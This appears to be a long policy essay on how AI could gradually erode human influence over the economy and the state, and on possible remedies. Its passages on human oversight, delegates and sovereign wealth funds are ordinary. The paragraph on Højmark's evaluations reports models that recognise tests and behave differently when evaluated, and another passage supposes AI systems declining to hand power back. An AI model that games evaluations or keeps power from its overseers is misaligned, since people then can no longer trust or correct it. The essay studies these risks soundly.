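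It may therefore help to ask who sets the goal and whether that person can change it along the way. This test works better for one passenger than for a whole economy. The importer's owner sets the goal of cheap coffee and can change it at any time, but she may go out of business if she spends more on staff than her rivals do. Her agent is helping her, but thousands of similar agents may together be taking away the former buyers' bargaining power.

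Evidence from workplaces is similarly ambiguous. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT working group's study of more than 20 companies. Workers did less manual operation and more supervision of automated systems, but the skills their jobs required did not change consistently. They may have gained authority or may be approving things they no longer understand. The article also cites a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that constant approval requests can wear down people's attention and that long periods of automation may erode the skills supervisors need.

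Override rates have the same problem. Suppose officials review 10,000 AI recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and correct 100. They override 1% of recommendations and catch half the errors. The next system makes only 50 errors, and they correct 40. The override rate has fallen to 0.4%, although they now catch 80% of the errors. An auditor who didn't know the error rates could not tell this improvement apart from a case where officials had stopped reading. One solution is to plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the officials catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons.

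### Where would the danger line be?

The most useful threshold would mark the point beyond which people could no longer regain their influence. No society has yet lost its influence to AI, so researchers have no cases from which to estimate that point. A labour share of 50% doesn't mark it, since the United States is above 50% on one official definition and below it on another.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence), but it intends the scale as conceptual shorthand, not a working measure. It distinguishes low influence at one moment from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to restore their influence. By that reasoning, a country at 0.3 whose people could still regain influence might be in less danger than one at 0.6 whose people could not.

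So it may be better to measure the ability to recover. According to Boudreaux, a loss of influence could become irreversible because the AI systems might not hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, or the systems might be too deeply embedded to remove at a reasonable cost. An institution can test for lost skills. The ministry could switch off its permit agents for one week a year and record how many permits its remaining officials issue. If they issued 60% of the usual number one year and 20% three years later, the ministry would have a clear warning, even if every official still had a seat and a vote.

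Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. They also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. These levels would depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require in each field. What counts as legitimate is a political judgement, so measurement can help set the levels but cannot determine them alone.

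### Targets and experiments

Once an indicator carries consequences, people will try to improve the number rather than what it measures, as in Christiano's story of flawed proxies. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Suppose the government of the invented economy required people to approve half of the spending that AI directs alone. Fund managers could click "approve" on 108 of the 216 units without reading anything. The share of spending that people direct would rise from 28% to 64%, but the economy would buy the same things. The labour share can be manipulated too, since owners who run their own companies can often pay themselves salaries instead of dividends.

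Planted errors and shutdown drills are harder to fake because people have to do the work to pass. A ministry might still prepare by keeping one well-trained team for that week, so auditors would need to choose the date and office without announcing them. Who collects the data also matters. Anthropic decides what its Economic Index measures and could stop publishing it. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts and rating scales so that others can apply them to other companies' assistants, but those companies would have to provide the conversations.

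Any effect of AI on the labour share is mixed with the effects of trade, interest rates and new laws, and nobody can rerun the US economy without AI agents to separate them. Evaluators who test a model for deception can make this kind of comparison. They can run the same scenario many times, change one detail and run it again, as Højmark and colleagues did with a model's beliefs about its grader, although they face a version of Goodhart's law when the model recognises the test.

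Researchers can compare firms or countries that adopt AI at different times, although early adopters tend to differ from late ones in other ways. The ministry could reduce this problem by introducing its agents first in offices chosen at random. Comparing those offices with the rest would show whether officials who work with agents lose skills or catch fewer errors. It would not show what happens once every office has agents and the state no longer depends on its officials.

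## How could institutions stay answerable to people they no longer need?

Governments heed people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, unless AI that obeys him can do that work. Elections and courts constrain governments too, but some of their force comes from the same dependence, since a president who cancels an election risks a general strike or a mutiny. If AI removes that risk, something else has to deter governments from ignoring the public.

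### The evidence from oil states

Drago and Laine compared a future with AI to oil states, which offer the closest real test. Political scientists call states that live on oil or similar income rentier states. Most of their theories predict that the ruler of such a state will use the money to keep taxes low and buy support, which helps an authoritarian government survive.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged this prediction with data going back to 1800. They used statistical models that compare each country with its own past, because oil states may differ from other states in many ways besides oil. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy, and concluded that at most eight of 53 resource-reliant countries might have suffered a political curse.

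Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate. With the threshold at $500 per person, the gap was fivefold. They also objected that the count of 53 countries had no comparison group. Most of those countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved further and faster.

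The timing suggests that oil protected autocrats only once they controlled the revenue. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and the money went to them instead.

In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some types of corruption. The size of the effect is less certain. Results depend on how researchers fill gaps in the data and whether they study a country's level of democracy or its chance of being a democracy.

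This evidence only partly applies to AI, because it mainly concerns lasting autocracies, while much of the worry about AI is that democracies will decay. The United States and Canada were among the eleven countries that already produced significant amounts of oil in 1960, and both stayed democratic. An established democracy might therefore keep its institutions for a long time after it stops needing most people's taxes. But oil states still need human officials and soldiers, as Drago and Laine noted, so they don't show what would happen in a state that needed neither.

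The history of the 1970s also poses a problem for proposals to tax AI and share the proceeds. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that states should tax the tokens (units of text) that AI models process, and that they must do so before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would make the state depend on AI revenue. Leaving the profits with AI companies would avoid that dependence but give the companies the influence instead.

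### A state that pays most people's income

The invented economy used earlier to compare measures of influence shows how far the shifted burden that Kulveit and colleagues warned about could go. AI raised its output from 100 units to 300, while wages fell from 60 to 30. In this version, a few families own nearly all the capital. Before AI, the state taxed all income at 30%. Afterwards, it taxes wages at 20% and capital income at 40%, still spends 30 units on public services, and pays the remaining revenue to the people who own no capital.

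| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | 30 | 114 |
| Part of it that comes from wages | 18 (60%) | 6 (5%) |
| Payments to people without capital | 0 | 84 |
| Their total income after tax | 42 | 108 |
| Share of that income the state pays | 0% | 78% |

People without capital are more than twice as well off, and they might gladly re-elect the government that arranged it. But a general strike now threatens 5% of the state's revenue, when it once threatened most of it. The government can also stop a payment and cut most people's income by 78%.

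Suppose people protest against a new surveillance law, and the government suspends payments to anyone convicted of blocking a road. An AI system applies the rule to each person at almost no cost, and no official can choose to overlook a case. Voters can still remove the government at the next election, but they have to campaign while living on money that their opponents control. If the government postpones the election, a court can declare this unlawful, but people can no longer enforce the ruling by striking, as they once would have, because few of them have jobs.

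The state now depends on the few families who own capital, because 95% of its revenue comes from taxing that capital. They can threaten to move it abroad, so the government may still listen carefully to them even though it no longer needs most voters.

The model in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) calculates how capable AI must be before its gains can fund a given payment to the public. That threshold falls as the public's share of the gains rises, so a state with a high tax on them could fund payments while AI still needed many human workers. Starting that early would help the public, because people could bargain over the terms while a strike would still be disruptive.

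Those terms could include a payment formula written into the constitution, or several independent funds so that no one ministry controls everybody's income. Such rules would make a breach slower and easier to notice, but not impossible. Most proposals for redesigning institutions therefore try to keep control of more decisions spread among many people.

### Faster votes and citizens' assemblies

Kulveit and colleagues call for democratic procedures that are faster, more representative and harder to undermine. Speed matters because democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *Full-Stack Alignment*). In the state that pays its citizens, a ministry with AI could redraft and apply the eligibility rules overnight. A legislature that needed a year to respond would be reviewing rules the ministry had already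 replaced several times. One remedy would be to make each new rule lapse after 30 days unless the legislature approved it, so that delay worked against the ministry.

AI could also help legislatures keep up. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests using AI to map what different groups want and to propose compromises. It predicts that existing institutions will adopt such tools while competing with new institutions built around AI from the start.

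Antoine Vergne, who advocates citizens' assemblies, doubts that elected bodies can adapt fast enough. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, he proposes standing assemblies of ordinary people drawn by lot. Separate panels would deal with AI safety, the economic transition, rights and global questions. Another would settle conflicts between them, and a public record would show every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Members could use AI to translate evidence, look for counter-arguments and simulate the effects of a policy.

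Members chosen by lot don't need campaign money, and a company cannot cultivate them for years beforehand because nobody knows who they will be. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members were chosen this way, met for seven long weekends in 2019 and 2020 and produced 149 proposals. European institutions have since run ten such panels with about 2,000 participants in all.

These examples show that ordinary people can work through a complicated subject. They are weaker evidence that an assembly can restrain a government, because the French members could only make recommendations. The president and parliament decided which proposals to adopt and how far to dilute them. The convention was also fairly slow by the standards of AI. An assembly with binding powers would be a stronger check, though its members would depend on state payments like everyone else. It would also be vulnerable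 to agenda control, the danger Moon and Boudreaux identified, if a ministry's AI chose the evidence members saw.

### Laws that people can follow

Kulveit and colleagues also propose requiring that AI systems and their output remain understandable to people in fields such as law and government. Suppose a ministry's AI sets each payment with a formula that uses 4,000 variables. The formula may match payments to needs more accurately than a one-page rule could. But if a woman's payment falls by a fifth, neither she nor her representative can tell whether the ministry made a mistake, changed its policy or punished her for protesting. The proposed requirement would make the ministry use the one-page rule and accept some badly matched payments.

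Citizens already delegate lawmaking, and *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that this is compatible with democracy as long as they can still understand, criticise and replace the people who act for them. By the same standard, not everybody would have to understand an AI system, provided that some people could build it, others could interpret it, those affected could challenge it and institutions could revise it. The paper recommends that governments consider which skills people lose by relying on AI repeatedly, as well as whether each decision is accurate. The 4,000-variable formula, for example, might pass every test of accuracy and bias and still leave the country with nobody who knows how to set a payment.

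Publishing the formula would not be enough. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) warns of "meaningless transparency", which it compares to the meaningless consent people give when they click through terms they haven't read. The paper goes further and argues that democracies have never been able to hold economic power to account, so they will not manage it with AI. This is too sweeping to guide what to build, since democracies have taxed, broken up and nationalised companies. But it does fit the case above, in which the few owners of capital supply nearly all the state's revenue.

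*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that treat human judgement as a slow and expensive step. Each time they bypass people, people become less able to judge, which makes bypassing them again more reasonable. Without safeguards, human capacity fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions, combined with guaranteed attention to high-impact problems, delayed this to between 25 and 35 years but did not prevent it. Nobody has observed an institution of the kind Sahoo models, so these timings mean little. The reasoning behind the delay, that a right to challenge decisions does little once nobody has the expertise to use it, is more useful.

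Sahoo therefore proposes deliberate inefficiency. People would have to weigh certain major decisions themselves, even where AI would decide better, because the ability to govern fades without practice. Only a supermajority could change the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems. Limits on corporate political speech and capital flows would make it harder to turn economic power into political power. These measures take money and time, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals.

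### A delegate for every citizen

An AI delegate could act for one person all the time, whereas votes and assemblies act for people collectively and only occasionally. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with automated competitors. Ryan Greenblatt went further in 2025 in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. He thought the problem would be mostly solved if everyone had a capable and loyal delegate before they lost power. Such a delegate could invest a person's savings as skilfully as other investors' AI did, and warn her when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government.

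A delegate can hardly be loyal to its user if its developer decides what loyalty means. Greenblatt's first preference was therefore a rule he calls mandatory interoperability for alignment and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour by adjusting its internal numbers. AI companies would have to let other firms fine-tune their models in depth, as well as change the models' written instructions, and inspectors would check that this access was genuine. Alternatively, the companies would hand their models to secure third parties that would run the service. Many firms could then offer versions of the same powerful model and compete over how well each version served its user.

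Greenblatt compares this to telecoms rules that separate a network from the services sold over it. AI companies could earn roughly as much as before, and they would not have to publish their models for anyone to copy. A shared safeguard would still block help with biological weapons and similar dangers, but developers could not otherwise use their terms of service to control what customers did.

Greenblatt preferred this to open-source AI, which he expected either to lag behind the leading companies or to be dangerous if it kept up. He gave low priority to tools that make workers more productive, because companies already have strong incentives to build them. He thought redistribution and defending democracy were good but less effective to work on now. He wrote the list in about an hour and a half, called it quick guesses, and did not consider the risk it addresses the most important one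 from AI.

Nothing like his rule exists yet. *Positive Alignment* points to the Linux Foundation, which governs two shared standards that connect AI agents to tools and to one another. Such standards let a citizen's delegate talk to a bank's agent, but they don't give anyone the right to retrain the model behind either one.

One reader of Greenblatt's list objected that AI delegates would arrive at the wrong time. While AI is still limited, a corporation's legal team will get far more out of it than a tired worker with no spare attention. Once AI is so good that the user's skill no longer matters, the worker will have already lost her influence, so her delegate will have nothing to bargain with.

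The same reader asked who would supply the delegates, since somebody has to train them and pay for the computing power used by people who earn nothing. The obvious supplier in the case above is the government that already pays those people's income. It could require, with apparent good reason, that every delegate put the law before its user, and then rewrite the law. Another reader answered that governments, parties and companies are not a single bloc, and some would resist an attempt by the others to seize the system. Requiring interoperability would help a little, because a user who distrusted one supplier could switch to another, but it would not help if the government controlled the only computing power she could afford.

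### When the other side has a better delegate

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) doubts that delegates would be enough even if every one were loyal. States and companies would have delegates too, and could spend far more on computing. Somebody who sues a large company today is at a disadvantage, but the company's best thinking still comes from a human brain, and she may outwit it. A cheap model would probably lose to the most expensive one available. A company can also make thousands of its agents work as a unit, while citizens' delegates have millions of different goals to reconcile. Kulveit still wants people to have delegates, but thinks they also need a state designed to protect their power. The state, however, is an institution that delegates were meant to restrain.

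An experiment supports him on unequal bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without consulting them. The company ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

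The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the results. This was a small pilot among colleagues, but it suggests that a citizen might not know she needed a better agent, and could not make up for a weak one with tougher instructions.

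In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts, and the stronger model in a family captured more of the gains whether it was buying or selling. Across different developers' models, capability did not reliably predict the winner. Patience moved the split by about 40 percentage points, compared with about 17 for capability within a family. If the same is true outside the experiment, a ministry that can wait for months and a claimant whose rent is due on Friday would not get equal results, even with equally capable models.

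*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two remedies. Governments could guarantee everyone a delegate of a certain standard, or certificates could ensure that agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching might work for two people trading a bicycle, but a citizen who needs a payment from the state cannot choose to deal with a less capable agent instead. The paper also notes that delegates might reduce existing inequalities, such as the power of online platforms over their users, so an imperfect delegate could still be better than none.

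Delegation creates a further difficulty, because people who want the best deal may do well to stop intervening, and rules on human deliberation are meant to preserve the habit of intervening. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), participants in a trading game could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. In all three versions, the AI's proposals created more total value than people's own. When the AI only advised, participants changed or ignored its suggestions and lost much of the benefit. Delegates did better because they skipped that step, although the evidence that individuals gained was only suggestive.

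### Aligning people, AI and institutions together

Some researchers want to align the whole system. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes governing groups of AI agents with a "governance graph" that sets out constraints on their behaviour. It also studies how roles, incentives and accountability shape what the agents do. This addresses the problem that agents that behave well individually can behave badly in a team. But the aim is to make the agents follow the system designers' preferences, so if the ministry draws the graph, its agents will enforce the ministry's payment rules more reliably.

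Edelman, David Duvenaud and their colleagues want to align AI and institutions at the same time with what people value. They trace how information about values gets lost on its way up through institutions, which can happen without anyone deciding that those values don't matter. For example, a person may want meaningful connection with friends, but the recommendation system records engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

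As a remedy, Edelman and colleagues propose a "thick" model of value, with enough structure to separate a lasting value from an impulse, an addiction or a slogan, and to record the reasons behind that value. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants describe what they would pay attention to in choosing the words of the response, such as whether the words were kind or supportive, and the method uses those answers instead of asking for a position on abortion. The paying state could get a much better idea of what its citizens want from this method than from a satisfaction score, but the method would not give it a reason to act on what it learned. In their own comparison of approaches, they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

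The most precise result comes from game theory. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, proved that several misaligned AI systems can, under certain conditions, serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned one. Their main condition is that some weighted mix of the systems' interests comes close to the user's:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε, for every action a and every state of the world y

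Here Uᵢ is what system i gains when the user takes action a, u is what the user gains, the weights wᵢ are zero or more, c is a constant, and ε is a small error.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Suppose three companies each build a system that values the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes that company's drug. Averaging the three systems' values gives the patient's benefit plus 0.1 for every drug, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as an honest adviser would.

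The proof covers equilibria, in which no system can gain by changing how it converses if the others don't change. If a perfectly aligned system could have led the doctor to the best choice, she also reaches it by talking to the three biased ones. In another version, she tests all the systems and then uses only the best one, and competition to be chosen has a similar effect. To check whether the condition is plausible, Collina and colleagues had up to 100 variants of a model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mix of the variants came substantially closer to the target judgements than any single variant did.

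This gives some support to Greenblatt's hope that firms offering differently aligned models would serve users well. But the condition fails when the systems share a bias. Suppose the best treatment is rest, which no company sells. The average adviser then adds 0.1 to every drug and nothing to rest, and no choice of weights removes the difference. AI suppliers may share such a bias, since they all gain when people hand over more decisions.

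The version with a trial period also assumes that the user can work out how well each system would serve her. The people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market could not do this. Above all, the theorem assumes that the user makes the final decision. The doctor writes the prescription, so the companies have to persuade her. A benefits office could give claimants some of this power today by letting them choose between advisers from rival suppliers. But in the state that pays most people's income, the ministry decides who gets paid and does not need to persuade the claimant.

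## Can people be guaranteed a role?

Even after the economy and the state can run without people, a government could promise them a job, an income (perhaps from a stake in automated companies) or a say in decisions. Discussions of AI often don't distinguish between the three, although a person can have any one of them without the others.

The law could make the coffee importer rehire one of its former buyers while the agent went on placing every order. It could give her a share of the importer's profits, though she might never learn what the company buys. Or it could give her the power to reject the agent's contracts, which is the only one of these measures that would give her direct influence over the importer.

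Her old job also gave her influence, because the importer needed her work and would have lost money if the buyers had gone on strike. A job that exists only because the law requires it gives her no such influence, since the importer would lose nothing if she stopped working. An income lets her choose what to buy, but it gives her little control over what companies and governments do. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, similarly distinguishes freedom from influence. Daly could decide which news stories to read, but she didn't know why they had appeared in front of her. She argues that teachers should have a say in whether an AI tool belongs in the classroom, and residents in whether a data centre comes to their area. Without a say, people could be comfortable but powerless. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that many in San Francisco regard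 this as one of the better outcomes.

A guaranteed say in decisions still needs support from the other guarantees. Someone who can reject a ministry's contracts may not dare to if the ministry also pays her rent.

### Duties to keep a human in charge

European Union law gives people a limited say over AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

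The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of this applies yet. In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical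 standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

Once it applies, Article 14 will require that somebody be able to override the system, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Outside remote biometric identification, it does not require a person to make or confirm each decision, and it sets no minimum number of overseers. If the ministry's permit agents counted as high-risk, the ministry might lawfully replace 20,000 officials with them and employ only a few dozen overseers.

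Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. But if an official signs everything the system recommends, the ministry can say that a person made the decision, so it was not based "solely" on automated processing. A court would then have to ask what the official contributed.

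*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for that contribution to be real. The official must know that she may override the system, and her training must include cases where it is known to be wrong. When she decides, she must be able to see the system's confidence level, the factors behind its recommendation and its limits. Overriding it must not harm her career, as it might if her managers judge her by how many cases she closes. A ministry could therefore remove most of the protection by changing its performance targets, without changing the law.

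### Do reviewers correct mistakes?

A court in Los Angeles shows how little a legal duty to check can achieve, even without AI. When a company sues somebody over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that its claim meets more than a dozen legal requirements. They spend about four minutes on each case, and the files average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined a random sample of 92 requests. Six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, but the court had granted all 92.

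Worledge and colleagues then tested an AI assistant on 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes for each case. Some worked alone, while others saw the assistant's recommendation on each requirement and the passages from the file that supported it. The students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

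This is encouraging evidence for human review, but the students worked under good conditions. They had a checklist and more than twice as much time as the court's staff. The questions had right answers, and the students could check a quoted passage faster than they could find it. Such conditions require more staff time. The court sends up to 30,000 of these requests a year for manual review, which takes up to 2,000 hours at four minutes each. The research assistants who audited the files needed 14.1 minutes per case, and at that pace the work would take up to 7,050 hours.

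Reviewers do much worse when the fault lies in a pattern across many decisions. In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 528 people chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs. Participants with no AI, or with a simulated AI that was neutral, picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the AI was moderately biased, they adopted its preference, whichever group it favoured. Even when it was severely biased, they followed its suggestions about 90% of the time, the trade publication HR Dive reported. Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single recommendation looked wrong, and a reviewer would have had to compare many to see the bias.

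Warning the reviewers may not help much either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each pair. Some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warned group followed their AI just as often as the other group followed the fair one.

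Inattention may be only part of the explanation. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the generic AI was the better predictor, with about 91% accuracy against 85%. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. This matters for incentive-driven drift because an employee with the final say may use it as her employer would want.

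The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of this study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. It recommended guidance on when to override AI and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would help with the problem in the University of Washington experiment by showing reviewers the pattern across their decisions.

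Judges are a useful comparison because they have more independence than most employees. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, reports mixed evidence on them. In one trial, judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. Other studies found that judges often override AI. Some judges predict better than the algorithm, apparently because they use information it lacks, but there is also evidence that racial bias drives some overrides. An official who often overrides a system is therefore not necessarily using good judgement.

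These studies mostly measure whether people make decisions more accurate or fairer, which is a risky basis for guaranteeing them a say. In the Los Angeles experiment, the assistant working alone was already more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. Students who used it did slightly better still on most requirements, but a more capable system might do better without them. If accuracy were the only reason to keep a reviewer, the court could dismiss her once that happened. A lasting guarantee would need another reason, such as the need for somebody who can refuse an unjust order, or Sahoo's argument that people who stop governing lose the ability to govern.

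### AI that needs people

People don't need a legal guarantee of a role as long as employers cannot do without them. Drago and Laine want to prolong that period by building AI that complements workers instead of replacing them.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, base this plan on tacit knowledge, which people have but seldom write down in the text AI learns from. For example, a resident who keeps hearing neighbours wish for a coffee shop knows something a large corporation could miss. Drago and Laine propose training an AI on one person's knowledge and aligning it to that person, who would direct it and keep what it earned.

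An agent sets goals, keeps track of its situation, makes plans and carries them out. *The Intelligence Curse* also proposes that developers build tools that do only some of these things and leave the rest to people. The importer's software might find suppliers and draft contracts, while a buyer decided which suppliers to trust. Better interfaces would help her direct the software quickly. If she and her colleagues also controlled their own data and could train models on it, an AI company could not simply absorb what they knew.

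In 2025, Drago and Laine had some market evidence for this approach. The fastest-growing AI start-up was Cursor, a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge, and they thought long projects were among AI's weakest areas. That evidence is already weaker because coding agents can now work alone for hours. They also expected AI to take longer to learn vague work that depends on context, and this may still hold in some jobs.

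Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, wants an earlier start and a later end to the period when AI is more capable than people but people working with AI are more capable still. He thinks developers aim for fully general agents partly because that target is easy to imagine, so showing them other useful designs could draw effort away from replacing people. He called this work neglected but did not think it was the most important.

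One reader doubted that it would help much, because full automation would still arrive soon afterwards. Advances that make AI a better assistant usually make it better at working alone too, and useful assistants attract more investment in AI generally. Another reader argued that replacing people is worth more than helping them.

Suppose an order takes an importer ten steps. An agent completes nine of them in seconds, but the importer's buyer needs a day for the tenth. The order still takes a day, and the importer still has to employ her. If the agent learns the tenth step, the order takes seconds and the importer can dismiss her. One buyer could now do the tenth step for many more orders, so the reader's claim that automating 90% of tasks brings almost no value goes too far. But the reader is right that the importer has most reason to automate the step that gives the buyer bargaining power.

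*The Intelligence Curse* accepts that complementary AI cannot protect people forever. It argues that a few extra years would still be valuable, because they would give voters time to respond and let more people acquire skills and capital before their work lost its value. It also concedes that better tools might mostly help the most talented. States and companies would then still have a reason to invest in people, but perhaps mainly to find the few they needed. The readers' objections are therefore strong against complementary AI as a permanent guarantee, but much weaker against it as a way to gain time for other reforms.

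### A share of what AI earns

People who can no longer earn a living from work could still live on what AI earns. *The Intelligence Curse* describes an economy in which each AI agent belongs to one person. The agent would use its owner's taste and judgement to earn money for her, and the state would tax her income, not the agent's activity. In principle, the state would then still depend on many taxpayers. But this works only while the owner's contribution improves the agent's work. Once it doesn't, a company can charge less for the same work because its agents have no individual owner to pay.

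Other proposals would pay people whether or not they contribute anything. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests a sovereign wealth fund that would own part of highly automated companies and have to pay a set percentage directly to citizens, as well as a constitutional duty on governments to meet people's basic needs. The money would support people, help them start their own ventures, and keep consumer businesses open. The token tax that *Position* proposed in 2026 would raise revenue from AI use without giving anybody a stake in the companies.

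The form of payment affects how much influence people have. A universal income paid from the yearly budget gives the government leverage over recipients. A fund with fixed rules is harder to cut, but somebody has to manage its shares. In the invented economy, capital earns 270 of the 300 units of output. A fund that owned a third of the capital would receive 90 units a year. If it paid out half, citizens would get 45 units, more than the 30 they earn in wages. But the fund's managers would control about a third of shareholder votes, and a rule about payments would not require them to ask citizens how to vote.

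Citizens could have a say if they elected the managers or instructed them on important votes, such as whether the importer should keep any human buyers. Individual shares would give each person a vote, but one too small to matter unless they could organise with other shareholders. People short of money might also sell their shares to the rich. Drago and Laine point to Russia's "shock therapy", a rapid economic transition in which a few oligarchs took over the country's resources.

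*The Intelligence Curse* also recommends banning AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards and serving as senior executives. Such a ban would be easiest to pass now, before companies want to give these roles to AI. It would ensure that a person always has the legal power to say no. But a director who approves whatever her AI agent recommends gives people little more influence than an official who signs every decision, so people in these roles would need the same conditions as human reviewers: time, information and freedom to disagree.

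### What it costs to protect a job

A government could also try to keep people in work by making AI as expensive as they are. Suppose a human buyer charges 50 to arrange a shipment and an AI agent can do it for 5. To equalize the two, the government must tax the agent's work by 45, or 900% of its cost. If the agent's cost then falls to 1, the tax must rise to 49, or 4,900%.

| | Agent costs 5 | Agent costs 1 |
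|---|---|---|
| Cost of a human buyer | 50 | 50 |
| Tax needed to match it | 45 | 49 |
| Tax as a percentage of the agent's cost | 900% | 4,900% |
| Agent's price if the tax rate stays at 900% | 50 | 10 |
| Shipments an untaxed firm can arrange for 50 | 10 | 50 |

Legislators would have to keep raising the tax as AI became cheaper. If they left the rate at 900%, the agent would cost 10 with tax, and the importer would dismiss its buyers. A fixed tax of 45 would also fail, because the agent would cost 46.

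The saving from evading the tax on one shipment rises only from 45 to 49. The evader's advantage over honest competitors grows much faster, because for the price of one taxed shipment it could once arrange ten and can now arrange fifty. It could also take on work that nobody would buy at 50, so it has more transactions to hide and more to gain from hiding them. An importer with 10,000 shipments a year could spend nearly 490,000 on lawyers, foreign subsidiaries or new names for its software and still save money.

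The importer may not need to break the law. Suppose the tax exempts any shipment that a person approves, and one buyer can approve 100 shipments in the time she once needed to arrange one. For those 100 shipments, the importer pays 100 for the agent's work and 50 for hers, a total of 150, instead of the 5,000 that human buyers would cost. The law has protected the work of one buyer in a hundred, and she probably has no time to read what she approves.

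A wage subsidy would avoid some of these problems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using taxes on AI revenue to support human participation in key sectors. If a buyer arranged a shipment, the government would pay the difference of 49, so the importer would have no tax to evade on it. But the buyer's job would depend on the public budget, and companies would have a reason to claim the subsidy for people who did nothing.

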